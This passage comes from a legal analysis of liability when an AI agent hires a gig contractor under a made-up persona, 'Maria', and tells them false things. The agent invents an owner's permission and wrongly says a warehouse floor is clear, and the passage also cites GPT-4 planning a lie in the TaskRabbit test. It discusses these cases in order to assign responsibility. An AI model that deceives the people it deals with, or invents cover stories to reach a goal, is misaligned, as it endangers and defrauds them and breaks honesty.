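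One objection is that a human-run business pays the damages, and the people who run it can be afraid of lawsuits. This doesn't seem decisive, since businesses have to take reasonable care in most of what they do. A more serious objection is that the proposal removes the line between carelessness and fraud that *Derry* established. A manager who writes "the floor is clear" without bothering to look at the plan does not commit fraud, so it would be strange to hold the same manager liable for fraud for carelessly letting software write that sentence. It isn't obvious that using an AI agent should increase a business's liability, though it shouldn't reduce it either.

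The objection is weaker in any state where careless statements already count as deceit. It also doesn't apply if Ayres and Balkin only want claimants to sue for negligence, as their main example suggests. They compare a model that invents crimes and attributes them to a real person to a defectively designed product, not to a lying journalist, and would require its designers to test it and filter its output. But a contractor who sued for negligence could not recover punitive damages and would face the limits that negligence law places on claims for financial loss.

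### Treating the software's conduct as intentional

Gervais and Nay would keep the concept of intention and apply it to software. They argue that the law has always used intent to decide when an agreement counts, who deserves blame and which risks need stricter rules, not simply to describe what someone was thinking. Courts infer intent from conduct, and they convict companies, which have no minds, by attributing employees' states of mind to them. A court could therefore treat an agent's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose and attribute it to the people behind the agent, without treating the software as a person.

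Gervais and Nay cite Ayres and Balkin as an example of "metaphysical denial", the view that software has no mind and so responsibility must always go back to a human. This is a little unfair, because Ayres and Balkin would also ascribe intentions to software, as Gervais and Nay acknowledge in a footnote. Both pairs want humans to pay, but Gervais and Nay would look closely at how the agent behaved, while Ayres and Balkin would look mostly at what precautions people took.

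Gervais and Nay ran an experiment to show that an AI agent's behaviour can be informative. The agent had to set up a web server despite repeated problems, such as missing software and corrupted settings. In 50 trials, it never switched to a different goal, even when it gave up. It usually tried another method instead of repeating a failed command, and it succeeded more often under the most severe conditions than under mild ones. Criminal courts treat such persistence in humans as evidence of purpose.

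The experiment is only partly relevant to fraud, because persistence shows what the agent was pursuing but not whether it had information that its statements were false. If the contractor had doubted that the owner agreed and the agent had responded by forging a letter of permission, its actions would look purposeful. But it could pursue the photographs just as persistently after misreading the site plan. A log in which the agent planned the lie, as GPT-4 did in the TaskRabbit test, would be better evidence.

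Inferring a state of mind also differs from attributing one. A judge who infers from a swindler's conduct that he was lying concludes that he actually knew the truth. Herschell explained that judges do this by drawing on their "experience of the ways of men", and they have no comparable experience of software. The analogy with companies has a similar weakness, because a company's employees do have minds. In *Armstrong*, the judges refused to find dishonesty even by combining the states of mind of two people.

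Gervais and Nay could reply that employers already pay for an employee's fraud even when they knew nothing about it. That is a good reply to the complaint that an innocent retailer should never pay for fraud, but it works only if the law lets a program take the place of the dishonest employee.

Their approach suits the story about the owner's permission better than the statement about the floor, because the agent needed the story to get anyone into the building, whereas the false answer about the floor may have been a plain mistake. Ayres and Balkin's approach suits the statement about the floor better, because a simple check against the site plan would have caught the error. Courts that want to stay close to existing law will probably adopt neither approach and ask whether any human was reckless.

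### Negligent misstatement

If nobody was reckless, the contractor can still sue for negligent misstatement, which Canadian and American lawyers usually call negligent misrepresentation. It is the main exception to the rule that negligence does not cover purely financial loss. Under section 552 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a business can be liable if it carelessly supplies false information to guide others in their business dealings and they justifiably rely on it. Some states allow fewer of these claims. Illinois, for example, generally limits them to defendants whose business is supplying information.

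According to Slaughter and May, the Taskforce would look for carelessness in how the AI was designed, tested and deployed, not in its output. The contractor could argue that the retailer should not have let the agent answer safety questions unsupervised, or that the deployer should have tested whether the agent could detect hazards on a plan. Neither argument requires the contractor to prove what the software knew.

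The best-known decision about a chatbot's careless statement is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided in February 2024. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot suggested that Moffatt could book at the normal price and apply for the reduced fare later. DWW's *BC tribunal finds Air Canada liable for inaccurate advice* reports that the chatbot also linked to a page on the same website that contradicted this. The airline refused a refund, and Moffatt claimed C$880.

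Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that this in effect treated the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". He called the argument "remarkable" and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page. He saw no reason for Moffatt to have to check one part of the website against another. CTV News' *Air Canada's chatbot gave a B.C. man the wrong information* reports that he awarded $650.88 in damages. Interest and fees brought the total to $812.02.

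Lawyers often cite the decision, but it has little authority. It comes from a small-claims tribunal that generally does not allow lawyers, and Daly (2024) points out in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, an email discussion among law professors, that an employee represented the airline. Wong notes in *Chatbots duty of care* that the tribunal found a duty of care without citing any earlier case. According to the law firm Lerners, Air Canada failed to explain how its chatbot worked. The tribunal therefore had no evidence of precautions to assess, and a company that could show careful testing might do better.

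### From customers to contractors

The tribunal based Air Canada's duty to Moffatt on their "commercial relationship as a service provider and consumer". The contractor is, if anything, the retailer's supplier rather than its customer, and courts often expect people in business to protect their own interests.

Negligent misstatement has always protected people in business as well as consumers. In *Esso Petroleum v Mardon* (1976), Esso told a prospective tenant that a petrol station would sell 200,000 gallons a year. The forecast was careless and far too high, and the English Court of Appeal held Esso liable to the tenant, who was going into business for himself. Esso had special knowledge, and the tenant relied on it. Similarly, a retailer that has the site plan has special knowledge, and a contractor who has never seen the building relies on it. The contractor arguably needs more protection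 than Moffatt, who could have found the right answer by following a link.

The harder problem is that the retailer was hidden. Air Canada's chatbot was on Air Canada's website, and English lawyers also emphasize whether a business presents a chatbot as speaking for it. Shoosmiths' *New tech, old law part 2* advises businesses to tell users that they are dealing with AI and that its answers may be wrong. The retailer did neither. It could argue that the contractor trusted Maria, an unknown person on a marketplace, and never relied on the retailer. A court should be reluctant to accept this, because a business that used a false name would then owe less care than one that used its own. The better view is that the retailer assumed responsibility by sending the agent to instruct workers.

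The contractor's own carelessness could still reduce the award. Freshfields notes that the Taskforce considers this particularly relevant in commercial settings. A contractor who breaks a door and walks into a dark building without a torch is an obvious candidate for such a reduction.

Negligence also covers fewer kinds of loss than fraud. English courts make a fraudster pay for all the loss that flows directly from the transaction, while a careless speaker pays only for losses within the scope of the duty. In *Khan v Meadows* (2021), which Wong identifies as one of the leading cases, a doctor carelessly led a woman to believe that she did not carry the haemophilia gene, and she had a son with haemophilia and autism. The UK Supreme Court held the doctor liable for the costs of the haemophilia but not the autism, because the consultation had concerned only haemophilia.

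The table applies this to the warehouse. It assumes that the contractor would have refused the job if they had known the truth about either statement, and that they have to pay for the door.

| False statement | Damages for fraud | Damages for negligent misstatement |
|---|---|---|
| The owner has agreed | $21,035 | $3,000 |
| The floor is clear | $21,035 | $18,000 |

If the retailer was careless about both statements, the contractor would recover $21,000 in negligence, $35 less than for fraud. If the court found the contractor a quarter to blame, the negligence award would fall to $15,750. English law does not allow that reduction for fraud, so proving recklessness would then increase the award by $5,285.

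## Whether a business answers for its software as it does for its staff

An employer is liable for its employees' frauds even if no manager knew about them. If the same rule covered software, the contractor would not have to show that anyone at the retailer was dishonest or careless. If a human employee told Maria's lies, the retailer would be liable for $21,035, which is $18,000 in medical bills, $3,000 for the door and $35 for travel. If software tells them and the retailer took reasonable care, an American contractor may recover only the $300 for the work and $35 for travel that the contract promised.

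### A human assistant who tells the same lies

The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* has two rules that could make the retailer liable for a human assistant's fraud. One of them, section 7.07, makes an employer liable for a tort that an employee commits within the scope of employment. That scope includes assigned work and anything else the employee does under the employer's control, but not an independent course of conduct that the employee does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. An assistant who invents an insurance survey to get the photographs is still doing the assigned job for the retailer's benefit. The rule applies only if the assistant is an employee, not an independent contractor.

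Section 7.08 applies to any agent, employed or not. It makes a principal liable for a tort that an agent commits while dealing with an outsider on the principal's behalf, or while claiming to, if the agent's apparent authority made the tort possible or helped to conceal it. Suppose the retailer posts the job under its own name and has an assistant answer questions. The contractor asks whether the floor is clear, and the assistant says it is, despite knowing from the site plan that it is not. Because the retailer put the assistant in a position to answer, the contractor could reasonably believe that the assistant spoke for the retailer. The false answer is fraud, and section 7.08 makes the retailer liable for it even if the retailer did not know about it.

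A principal can be liable for an agent's lie that does not benefit it. In *Lloyd v Grace, Smith & Co* (1912), a widow consulted a Liverpool law firm about her property. The firm's managing clerk persuaded her to sign documents that were supposed to let him sell two cottages for her but actually transferred them to him. The firm did not know about the fraud and, unlike the retailer, which gets its photographs, gained nothing from it. The House of Lords still held the firm liable because it had left the clerk in charge of that kind of business.

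Maria's original story fits section 7.08 less well. The contractor has never heard of the retailer, so nothing the retailer did could suggest that Maria spoke for it, and she never claims to. Oddly, this leaves a business that hides completely better off than one that hires openly. If Maria is an employee, section 7.07 removes that advantage, because it does not depend on what the contractor believed. If she is a freelancer, the contractor would generally have to show that the retailer authorized the deceit or approved it afterwards.

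### Why these rules stop at software

Both sections require an agent who commits a tort, and the Restatement's definition of an agent requires a person. Its official comments treat computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". If a program malfunctions, even in a way that neither its designer nor its user foresaw, the consequences for the user are the same as for any other malfunctioning instrument. The comments, written in 2006, describe this as the position "at present", so a court could decide that today's AI agents are different, but it would still have to explain who had committed the tort.

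The instrument rule helps the contractor much more in contract than in tort. In contract, the software's offer counts as the user's own, which is usually enough to hold the user to it. In tort, someone whose ladder falls on a passer-by is not automatically liable, because the passer-by normally has to prove that the owner was careless in choosing, maintaining or using it. So if the AI agent is an instrument, the contractor knows whom to sue but still has to show that the retailer was careless.

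The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce reached a similar conclusion for England in its Legal Statement. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that vicarious liability depends on another legal person being liable for the harm, and an AI is not a legal person. The retailer can still be vicariously liable for a human employee, such as a manager who carelessly disabled a check against the site plan. Mandagere's *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026) describes the general case, in which one person's negligence leads to an AI harm and another person answers for that negligence. The contractor would then have to prove what the manager did wrong, which would not be necessary if the retailer were vicariously liable for the software.

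This matters less in England than in the United States, because section 2(1) of the Misrepresentation Act already makes the retailer liable to the contractor without proof of dishonesty. It matters more to English claimants who have no contract with the retailer, such as the warehouse owner.

### Duties that a business cannot hand over

The final version of the Legal Statement includes an exception for non-delegable duties, which was missing from the consultation draft. A person who owes such a duty remains responsible for its performance even after giving the work to somebody else. Mandagere lists an employer's duty to provide a safe system of work, a hospital's treatment of its patients, and work on a highway that endangers the people using it. If an NHS trust buys a diagnostic tool that harms a patient, the trust cannot escape liability by blaming the developer. According to Mishcon de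 Reya, the trust is likely to be liable even if it was not negligent in allowing the use of AI. The law firm Mills & Reeve adds that the trust could then seek a contribution from the developer at fault.

This exception protects the people it covers almost as fully as vicarious liability would have, but it probably does not cover the contractor. In the leading English case, *Woodland v Swimming Teachers Association* (2013), a ten-year-old suffered a serious brain injury during a school swimming lesson run by outside contractors. The UK Supreme Court held that the education authority owed her a non-delegable duty. Lord Sumption emphasized that claimants who are owed such a duty are especially vulnerable or dependent, and are already in the defendant's care when the harm occurs. An adult who accepts one job from a stranger on a marketplace is in a very different position.

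An employee is much better placed than a contractor. If Luna managed a shop in London and told the staff that a broken ladder was safe, Andon Labs could not defend an injured employee's claim by blaming Luna. A contractor would therefore gain a lot by persuading a court that the job was really employment, whatever the platform's terms call it. That argument is difficult for someone hired for a single errand, but stronger for someone who took instructions from the same agent every day.

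The exception is also hard to apply to software, because in *Woodland* Lord Sumption required the person who took over the work to have been negligent, and software cannot be negligent. In the NHS example, the developer's fault meets this requirement. If the developer was careful too, a court would have to decide whether the trust breaches its duty whenever the tool performs worse than a competent clinician. Mishcon de Reya's summary suggests that it might, but that would significantly extend *Woodland*.

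American agency law has a comparable rule in section 7.06 of the Restatement. A principal whom the law or a contract requires to protect someone cannot avoid liability by delegating that duty, "whether or not the delegate is an agent". This wording helps the contractor because software cannot be an agent. The contractor would still need to show that the retailer owed a duty of protection.

### Treating the lie as the retailer's own

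The simplest way to deal with the missing agent is to treat the software's statements as the business's own, which requires no agent. On this view, the retailer used software to tell the contractor that the floor was clear. UETA treats electronic offers this way, and the tribunal in *Moffatt* took the same approach to Air Canada's chatbot.

This view applies to the user, and to the deployer only if the deployer also used the agent, for example by hiring through its own account. The contractor could separately accuse the deployer of careless design. Against the retailer, the contractor can claim the fee, cancel the contract or, if the retailer was careless about both the owner's permission and the floor, recover up to $21,000 for negligent misstatement. The contractor cannot recover for fraud unless somebody at the retailer had scienter.

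Treating software as a tool spares a court from pretending that it has a mind or a legal status. But "tool" is an odd word for software that makes up its own cover story. The retailer chose only to get photographs, so it had less control over the method than a person has when aiming a hammer.

If courts follow *Armstrong v Strain*, treating the agent's files as the retailer's own knowledge would not make the statement fraudulent. The tool view therefore works best for claims that do not depend on anyone's state of mind.

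### Treating the software like an employee

Other scholars, including the law professor Anat Lior, would extend employers' liability to software by analogy. The usual reasons for making employers pay support this. The business profits from the work, chooses who or what does it, can supervise or replace the worker, and is usually better able to pay or insure. These reasons apply whether or not the worker is human. Incentives also favor the extension, because under the present rules a retailer can reduce its exposure to fraud claims by replacing a human assistant with software that makes the same false statements.

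An employer is liable for an employee's torts but not for everything the employee does, so a court would need a way to decide when software has done the equivalent of committing a tort. It could ask whether a human assistant with the same information would have committed a tort by sending the same message. The agent had the site plan and wrote that the floor was clear. A human who had read the plan and sent that message would have committed fraud, or at least been careless, so the retailer would owe $21,035 or $21,000.

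Ramakrishnan, writing in the Yale Journal on Regulation, discusses "artificial negligence" and what he calls the baseline problem. Comparing the agent to a human is one possible baseline, but it can be too lenient. An agent that can read 10,000 pages in a few minutes should perhaps catch a warning on page 8,000 that a busy assistant would miss. In 2019, an expert group advising the European Commission suggested using the human standard until the technology outperformed people, and then the standard of comparable technology that the business could be expected to use. This is sensible, but it would require expert evidence about other agents in a dispute over what may be a small sum.

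A court would also have to decide whose employee the software resembles. The retailer assigns the work and can stop using the agent, while the deployer writes the standing instructions that shape its behavior. Courts have faced this problem when one company lends a worker to another. In *Viasystems v Thermal Transfer* (2005), a fitter's mate worked for one company under the supervision of another company's fitter. He broke a factory's sprinkler system and caused a flood. The English Court of Appeal held both companies vicariously liable because both were entitled to control how he worked.

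On that reasoning, the retailer and the deployer could both be liable to the contractor. But a court might decide that the software is more like an outside firm the retailer hired to produce a result. The retailer would then not be liable, and the contractor would naturally sue the deployer. *Acting with AI* proposes something similar for cases where the user set only a harmless goal.

Of these approaches, the employee analogy has the best policy arguments but the least legal authority. The Taskforce rejects it for England, and an American court that adopted it would have to depart from the Restatement's comment on software. Courts sometimes extend doctrines this far, but a retailer's lawyer would have good reason to argue that legislators should decide.

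### Two warnings about borrowing agency law

Desai and Riedl think rules written for people are the wrong way to manage software. Incentives and penalties discipline a human agent, but an AI agent has no salary or reputation to lose. They also worry that describing software as a human representative helps those who want to argue that software is becoming conscious. For these reasons, they prefer technical safeguards.

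In the warehouse example, a marketplace interface that refused any job inside a building until the owner had confirmed it would probably have prevented both the broken door and the fall. Without such a check, a court would still have to decide who pays the $18,000. Desai and Riedl's approach could help the court indirectly, because a cheap and widely used safeguard is good evidence of what a careful deployer or platform would have done.

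Their point about penalties is a stronger objection to relying on software's loyalty than to compensating outsiders. Employers' liability is meant to make the employer pay and supervise, which can work whether or not the worker fears a lawsuit. The contractor is one of the outsiders with whom agents deal, and *Agents Aren't Agents*, a position paper submitted to a 2026 machine-learning conference, observes that protecting such outsiders is a major and often overlooked aim of agency law.

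*Agents Aren't Agents* focuses more on who the principal is. A human assistant normally takes instructions from one employer, but the user and the companies that train, host and adapt an AI model all influence its behaviour. A developer's safety instructions can also override the user's requests. The agent therefore can't give the user the undivided loyalty that agency law expects, and forcing it to would remove safeguards against illegal requests.

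In the paper's example, a literary agency called LitAI uses software to pitch new authors' books to publishers. The paper argues that LitAI, not the software, is the author's legal agent. The software can't be LitAI's subagent either, because a subagent must be personally liable and put the author's interests ahead of LitAI's. The paper concludes that the only plausible arrangement is for the service provider to be the agent and take full responsibility for what its software does.

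If a court adopted this view, the deployer would be the retailer's agent. Agents are liable for their own torts even when they act within their authority, so the contractor could sue the deployer directly. A limit on liability in the deployer's terms with the retailer would not normally affect the contractor, who never agreed to those terms. The retailer might also be liable under section 7.08 if it had hired openly.

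But selling software does not make a company the retailer's agent. The company has to agree to act for the retailer and under the retailer's control. A deployer that runs the hiring service and handles each job might have agreed to that, but one that sold a program and never heard of the warehouse has not. Somebody at the deployer must also have been dishonest or careless, unless "full responsibility" means liability without fault, which agency law does not currently provide. Still, the deployer probably has better records than the retailer, and it may have received complaints from other customers.

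The table compares the results in the warehouse example, assuming that the contractor has to pay for the door and that the court does not reduce damages for the contractor's own carelessness.

| Approach | Retailer | Deployer | Most the contractor could recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria is a human employee | Liable without fault | Not involved | $21,035 |
| Software is the retailer's tool | Liable if careless | Liable only for its own carelessness | $21,000 |
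| Software is like an employee | Liable without fault | Possibly liable as well | $21,035 |
| The deployer is the retailer's agent | Possibly liable if it hired openly | Liable if careless | $21,000 |

The tool and deployer rows assume that nobody was reckless. If somebody was, the contractor could claim $21,035 for fraud there too.

### Mobley v. Workday

In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of a federal court in California allowed a claim that treats a software vendor as its customers' agent. Derek Mobley, who is Black and over 40 and has anxiety and depression, sued Workday for discrimination. He said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through employers that used Workday's screening software and been rejected every time. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later.

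Workday answered that it was only a software vendor. But the federal discrimination statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer, and other courts had applied this to outside companies that took over an employer's traditional functions. Lin held that Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday was such an agent, because its customers had delegated the rejection of applicants to its software. She saw no basis for treating "an automated agent" differently from "a live human one", since the courts had always looked at the function the employer delegated.

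Lin also explained that if an employer used a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and then excluded everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker would not be the employer's agent, because the spreadsheet takes no part in the decision. The same goes for an email service that delivers a rejection. An AI agent that writes a job post, picks a worker and answers questions about the site is much closer to Workday's alleged product than to a spreadsheet.

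One of Lin's hypotheticals resembles the problem with Maria. A vendor knowingly sells a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, and the employers who use it don't know it does this. The employers don't intend to discriminate, so if the vendor is not an agent, nobody seems to be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin thought Congress had written "agent" into the statutes to close that gap. The vendor in her hypothetical has a guilty mind, however, and nobody in the warehouse example does. Mobley's claim of intentional discrimination failed because he had not alleged that Workday meant employers to use its tools to discriminate. His claim of disparate impact, which concerns a hiring practice's effects and doesn't require intent, survived.

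The decision therefore gives the contractor an argument about the deployer's role, but does not by itself give the contractor a claim. The alleged agent was the company Workday, not its software. The court was interpreting discrimination statutes, which generally protect employees and job applicants, not independent contractors. It was also deciding whether an agent is itself liable, whereas the contractor wants the retailer to pay for what an agent did.

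Lin's idea of an agent also differs from the Restatement's. She noted that Workday's customers were not alleged to have tight control over Workday or its tools, and treated this as a reason to make Workday separately liable. At common law, a principal's right of control is part of what makes someone an agent. A deployer could therefore accept everything in *Mobley* and still argue that it is not the retailer's agent for purposes of fraud.

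The case is also far from over. When Lin refused to dismiss the claims, she had to assume that Mobley's allegations were true. In May 2025, the court provisionally let other applicants join the age discrimination claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reports a June 2026 ruling that claims under California law could proceed because Workday is headquartered in the state.

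*Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up the group and opposed nationwide classes. Workday says recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject, so a court could only judge job by job whether Workday was an agent. It also says applicants reported the same outcomes from the 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features as from the nearly 500 that had not. The hearing is set for 9 March 2027. If Workday is right about the recruiters, its software may be more like a spreadsheet than Mobley alleged.

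### Laws against blaming the machine

California's Assembly Bill 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, deals with part of the problem. If someone sues over harm allegedly caused by an AI, defendants who developed, modified or used the AI may not argue that it caused the harm autonomously. The law covers the retailer, the deployer and the developer in the warehouse example, so none of them could avoid liability in California by saying that the agent came up with Maria on its own.

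AB 316 bars defendants from arguing that the AI acted autonomously, but it does not create a claim. The contractor still has to prove every element of fraud or negligence, and defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. If the contractor sues for fraud, the retailer hardly needs the barred defence, because it can deny scienter by saying that nobody there knew about the lie.

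Negligence is harder to sort out. The retailer can argue that it tested the agent on 500 jobs and could not have foreseen a false answer about a floor, but not that the agent's making its own decision alone clears it of liability. The two arguments are similar enough that courts will probably have to decide which one a defendant is really making.

The bar is most likely to matter when a defendant admits carelessness but says the agent's independent choice broke the chain of causation. English law may reach much the same result without a statute. Mandagere reports that the Legal Statement compares an autonomous AI to a child, whose limited autonomy usually does not break the chain even when the child acts deliberately. By that reasoning, a retailer that carelessly let its agent answer safety questions could not argue that the agent's answer was a separate cause of the fall.

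Utah passed a narrower rule in 2024. A business accused of breaking a consumer protection law enforced by the state's Division of Consumer Protection cannot defend itself by saying that generative AI made the unlawful statement or carried out the unlawful act. This rule helps a customer misled by a chatbot. A contractor sells a service rather than buying one, so they would first have to find a consumer law that protects people selling their own labour.

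Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports that Connecticut has a similar rule: since 1 October 2026, employers cannot use AI as a defence to discrimination claims. Such a rule can help a rejected job applicant more than a deceived contractor, because some discrimination claims depend only on a hiring practice's effects, while fraud always depends on what somebody knew or believed.

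## When the deceived contractor is injured or harms someone else

An employer's automatic liability for its staff probably does not extend to software, so the contractor will usually have to prove that a person was careless to recover the $18,000 in medical bills. In a similar case, *AI is hiring* (Mixon, 2026) asks who employs a gig worker who breaks an ankle while photographing warehouse equipment for an AI agent. The contractor may also be liable to the warehouse owner, who wants $3,000 for the door the contractor broke.

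### Careless assurances about safety

To win a negligence claim, the contractor has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the injury, and that this kind of harm was foreseeable. The duty is easier to establish for a physical injury than for a financial loss such as an unpaid fee. Under section 311 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, people who negligently give false information are liable for physical harm to someone who reasonably acts on it. They can be negligent in failing to check the information or in how they communicate it.

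The California Supreme Court discussed this rule in *Garcia v. Superior Court* (1990), in which a parole officer allegedly reassured a woman about her safety before a parolee killed her. The court explained that a claimant needs a special relationship with the defendant only if the claim is that the defendant failed to act. Telling someone that they are safe is an act, so the contractor doesn't need a special relationship with the retailer to sue over the statement "the floor is clear". If the agent had said nothing about the floor, the retailer could argue that it merely failed to warn, and the contractor would have to respond that sending a person into the building was a risky act.

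Section 310, which the California Supreme Court quoted in *Randi W. v. Muroc Joint Unified School District* (1997), covers worse conduct. It applies to people who know that their statement is false, or know that they lack the knowledge they claim to have. A manager who hadn't looked at any of the sites but told the agent to assure every worker that their site was safe could be liable under it.

### What a careful business would have done

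Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, argues that tort law needs targeted changes, not a complete overhaul, to deal with AI agents. Those changes would generally make developers liable without fault, while users would still be liable only for negligence. (Herbosch uses "deployer" for whoever chooses to rely on the agent, here the retailer, and "developer" for all the suppliers together.) Everyone must take reasonable care when their conduct puts others at risk of physical harm, and using an AI agent doesn't raise that standard or create a special duty of care. For Herbosch, the user's carelessness consists of unreasonably relying on the agent, so a court would look at what people decided before the agent wrote anything.

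The retailer decided what the agent could do by connecting it to an account that could hire people and giving it $400. If the agent had only been able to view worker profiles, it could not have sent anyone into the building. The retailer also wrote the instructions, asking for pictures of the inside of a rival's warehouse without telling the agent to get the owner's permission or pass on any hazards it found.

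Testing is mainly the job of the software firm that built the agent. Herbosch writes that suppliers have two duties: to make the software reliable and to explain how to use it safely. Before selling an agent that hires people for site visits, the firm could have given it some plans with marked hazards and asked it whether the floors were clear. If it sometimes missed a hazard, the firm should have fixed this or warned its customers. (A claim against the company that trained the underlying model raises further problems.)

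Supervision is harder to get right. A business can check every message, only the notable ones, or just the agent's general performance. Herbosch points out that people who see too many warnings stop paying attention to them. A manager who had to approve 200 messages a day would soon approve them without reading. It would be better to hold only messages about safety or permission to enter for approval, which would have caught both dangerous lies in the warehouse example.

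To decide whether a precaution was worth taking, Herbosch suggests the formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), an opinion by Judge Learned Hand. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if its burden, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

B < P × L

Suppose one unchecked assurance in 1,000 leads to an $18,000 injury, an expected loss of $18 per assurance. If a manager could compare the message with the site plan in five minutes, at a cost of $3, skipping the check would be negligent. The check would be worth making unless the chance of injury was below one in 6,000. Courts rarely have such exact figures, but the example shows why a business can't excuse itself by saying that its agent is usually right.

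Herbosch would also expect more care from users who understand an agent's limits, to the point where their liability is close to strict. He also takes into account the information that the supplier provided, so a retailer could not lower the standard by leaving the warnings unread.

### Foreseeability and causation

Krook doubts that users will often be liable in negligence, because an agent may make hundreds of decisions after a single instruction and the user can't foresee them all. Herbosch replies that a defendant has to foresee only the category of harm, not exactly how it happens. The retailer needed to foresee that a person sent into an unfamiliar building on bad information might get hurt, but it did not need to foresee Maria or the pit.

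Herbosch has the better argument here, but it partly assumes that current AI systems do specific tasks with easily identifiable risks, which isn't true of an agent that can hire anyone to do almost anything. Because the retailer deliberately connected its agent to a hiring account, it has a weak defence if it says it never expected the agent to send a person anywhere. That defence would be stronger if the retailer had given the agent only a web browser and the agent had opened a marketplace account by itself. Krook accepts that users will find it harder to claim surprise as the risks become common knowledge.

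The contractor must also show that proper care would probably have prevented the fall. People make mistakes too, so the agent's error alone doesn't prove this. It is easy to show if the retailer was at fault for not having someone check safety messages, because a manager with the plan open would have seen the pit. It is harder if the software firm was at fault for testing the agent too little, because a well-tested agent might have made the same mistake.

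Missing records could make this worse. According to Mandagere, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce suggests that English courts may judge a claimant's evidence generously if the defendant should have recorded what its AI did and failed to. Experts may also be able to fill gaps with experiments. If the same version of the agent still exists, they could give it the same plan and question 50 times and count how often it says the floor is clear.

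### Why hirers owe independent contractors so little

Even a careless retailer may have a defence against an injured contractor that it would not have against an injured passer-by. In California, this defence is called the Privette doctrine, after a 1993 case. The law presumes that anyone who hires an independent contractor also hands over responsibility for workplace safety, so the hirer is usually not liable if the contractor or the contractor's workers are injured.

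Justice Groban (2021), in *Gonzalez v. Mathis*, gives four reasons for the doctrine. Hirers usually have no right to control the work. Contractors can include the cost of insurance and precautions in their price. They can get workers' compensation, an insurance scheme for injuries at work. They are normally experts in their work.

These reasons don't fit the warehouse contractor well. A contractor who was told there was no pit couldn't have charged extra for the risk, and knowing how to take photographs doesn't make someone an expert on industrial floors. But California has already applied the doctrine to people who work alone and have no workers' compensation insurance. Luis Gonzalez, a window cleaner without this insurance, slipped from a roof while walking along a path about 20 inches wide. He had complained about the roof months earlier. He lost because he knew about the danger, and the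 court refused to make an exception for known hazards that no reasonable precaution could avoid.

The retailer could probably use the doctrine even if the contractor never heard of it. In the California Court of Appeal's *Andrews v. Wagner* (2025), a homeowner's insurer arranged for an inspection company to photograph and assess her house. The company's inspector, Robert Andrews, fell down steps in the back garden. He argued that the homeowner hadn't hired anyone, but the court treated both her and the insurer as hirers. Andrews also admitted that the steps were in plain sight and that he hadn't been looking where he was going.

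If the software firm only supplied the agent, an injured contractor might find it easier to sue the firm than the retailer, at least in California, because the firm did not hire the contractor or delegate any work.

The warehouse owner may not be able to use the Privette doctrine either. In a 2022 case that the California Court of Appeal distinguished from *Andrews*, a man hired by a shopping centre's tenant to remove a sign fell through part of the roof. The centre's owner could not rely on Privette because it had not hired him. Trespassing does not automatically defeat an injured person's claim in California. But an owner who locks a building and expects no visitors will usually have taken reasonable care to protect strangers from a pit inside.

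### Hazards that the hirer conceals

The California Supreme Court's *Kinsman v. Unocal Corporation* (2005) created the exception that looks most useful to the contractor. Ray Kinsman, a carpenter, breathed in asbestos dust while putting up scaffolding at Unocal's oil refinery in the 1950s and later developed mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. A jury found Unocal 15% responsible and awarded more than $3 million against it. The Supreme Court held that Unocal could be liable for failing to warn about a hidden hazard, but ordered a new trial because the judge had not made clear that this was the only basis for liability.

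The claimant has to prove that the landowner knew or should have known about a concealed hazard that already existed on its property, that the contractor did not know about the hazard and could not reasonably have discovered it, and that the landowner failed to warn the contractor. The court reasoned that hirers can't delegate responsibility for safety while withholding the information contractors need to stay safe.

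That reasoning applies fully to the pit, but the rule doesn't, because the retailer doesn't own or occupy the warehouse. The court stressed that the exception covers only hazards on the landowner's own premises. It had earlier refused to hold hirers liable just for knowing more than the contractor about a danger, and the retailer would argue that the contractor was reviving that theory.

The contractor can point to *Sandoval v. Qualcomm Incorporated* (2021), where Justice Cuéllar summarizes the *Kinsman* exception as applying to a "hirer" who withholds critical information about a concealed hazard, without repeating that the hirer must own the land. A court could take this as a reason to extend the exception to hirers who don't own the land, although the issue didn't arise in *Sandoval*.

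The better answer is that the retailer did more than keep quiet. Hirers are also liable if they keep control over part of the work and use that control carelessly in a way that contributes to the injury. Groban explains that "inducing injurious action or inaction through actual direction" can be enough, but knowing about an unsafe practice is not. If the agent said the floor was clear and told the contractor to walk to the back wall and photograph the shelves, that looks like direction. If the agent only posted a job and answered one question, the retailer could fairly argue that the contractor chose how to do the work.

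The contractor's chances of recovering damages also depend on the state. In 2005, the California Supreme Court surveyed other states' rules for landowners and found no dominant approach. Louisiana applied ordinary negligence law, for example, while a Missouri court held the hirer liable only if it had kept control of the site and the work. Privette and its exceptions therefore may not apply outside California.

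### A site plan that only the agent has read

If a court did extend *Kinsman* to the retailer, it would have to decide whether the retailer "knew, or should have known" about the pit. Nobody at the retailer had looked at the plan. A plan stored in the agent's files is probably not enough for fraud, which requires dishonesty. But *Kinsman* requires only that the hirer should have known, so a court doesn't have to decide whether software knows things.

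If a manager had given the agent the plan, the answer is fairly easy, because a reasonable business that sends someone into a building checks the plan it already has or makes sure somebody else does.

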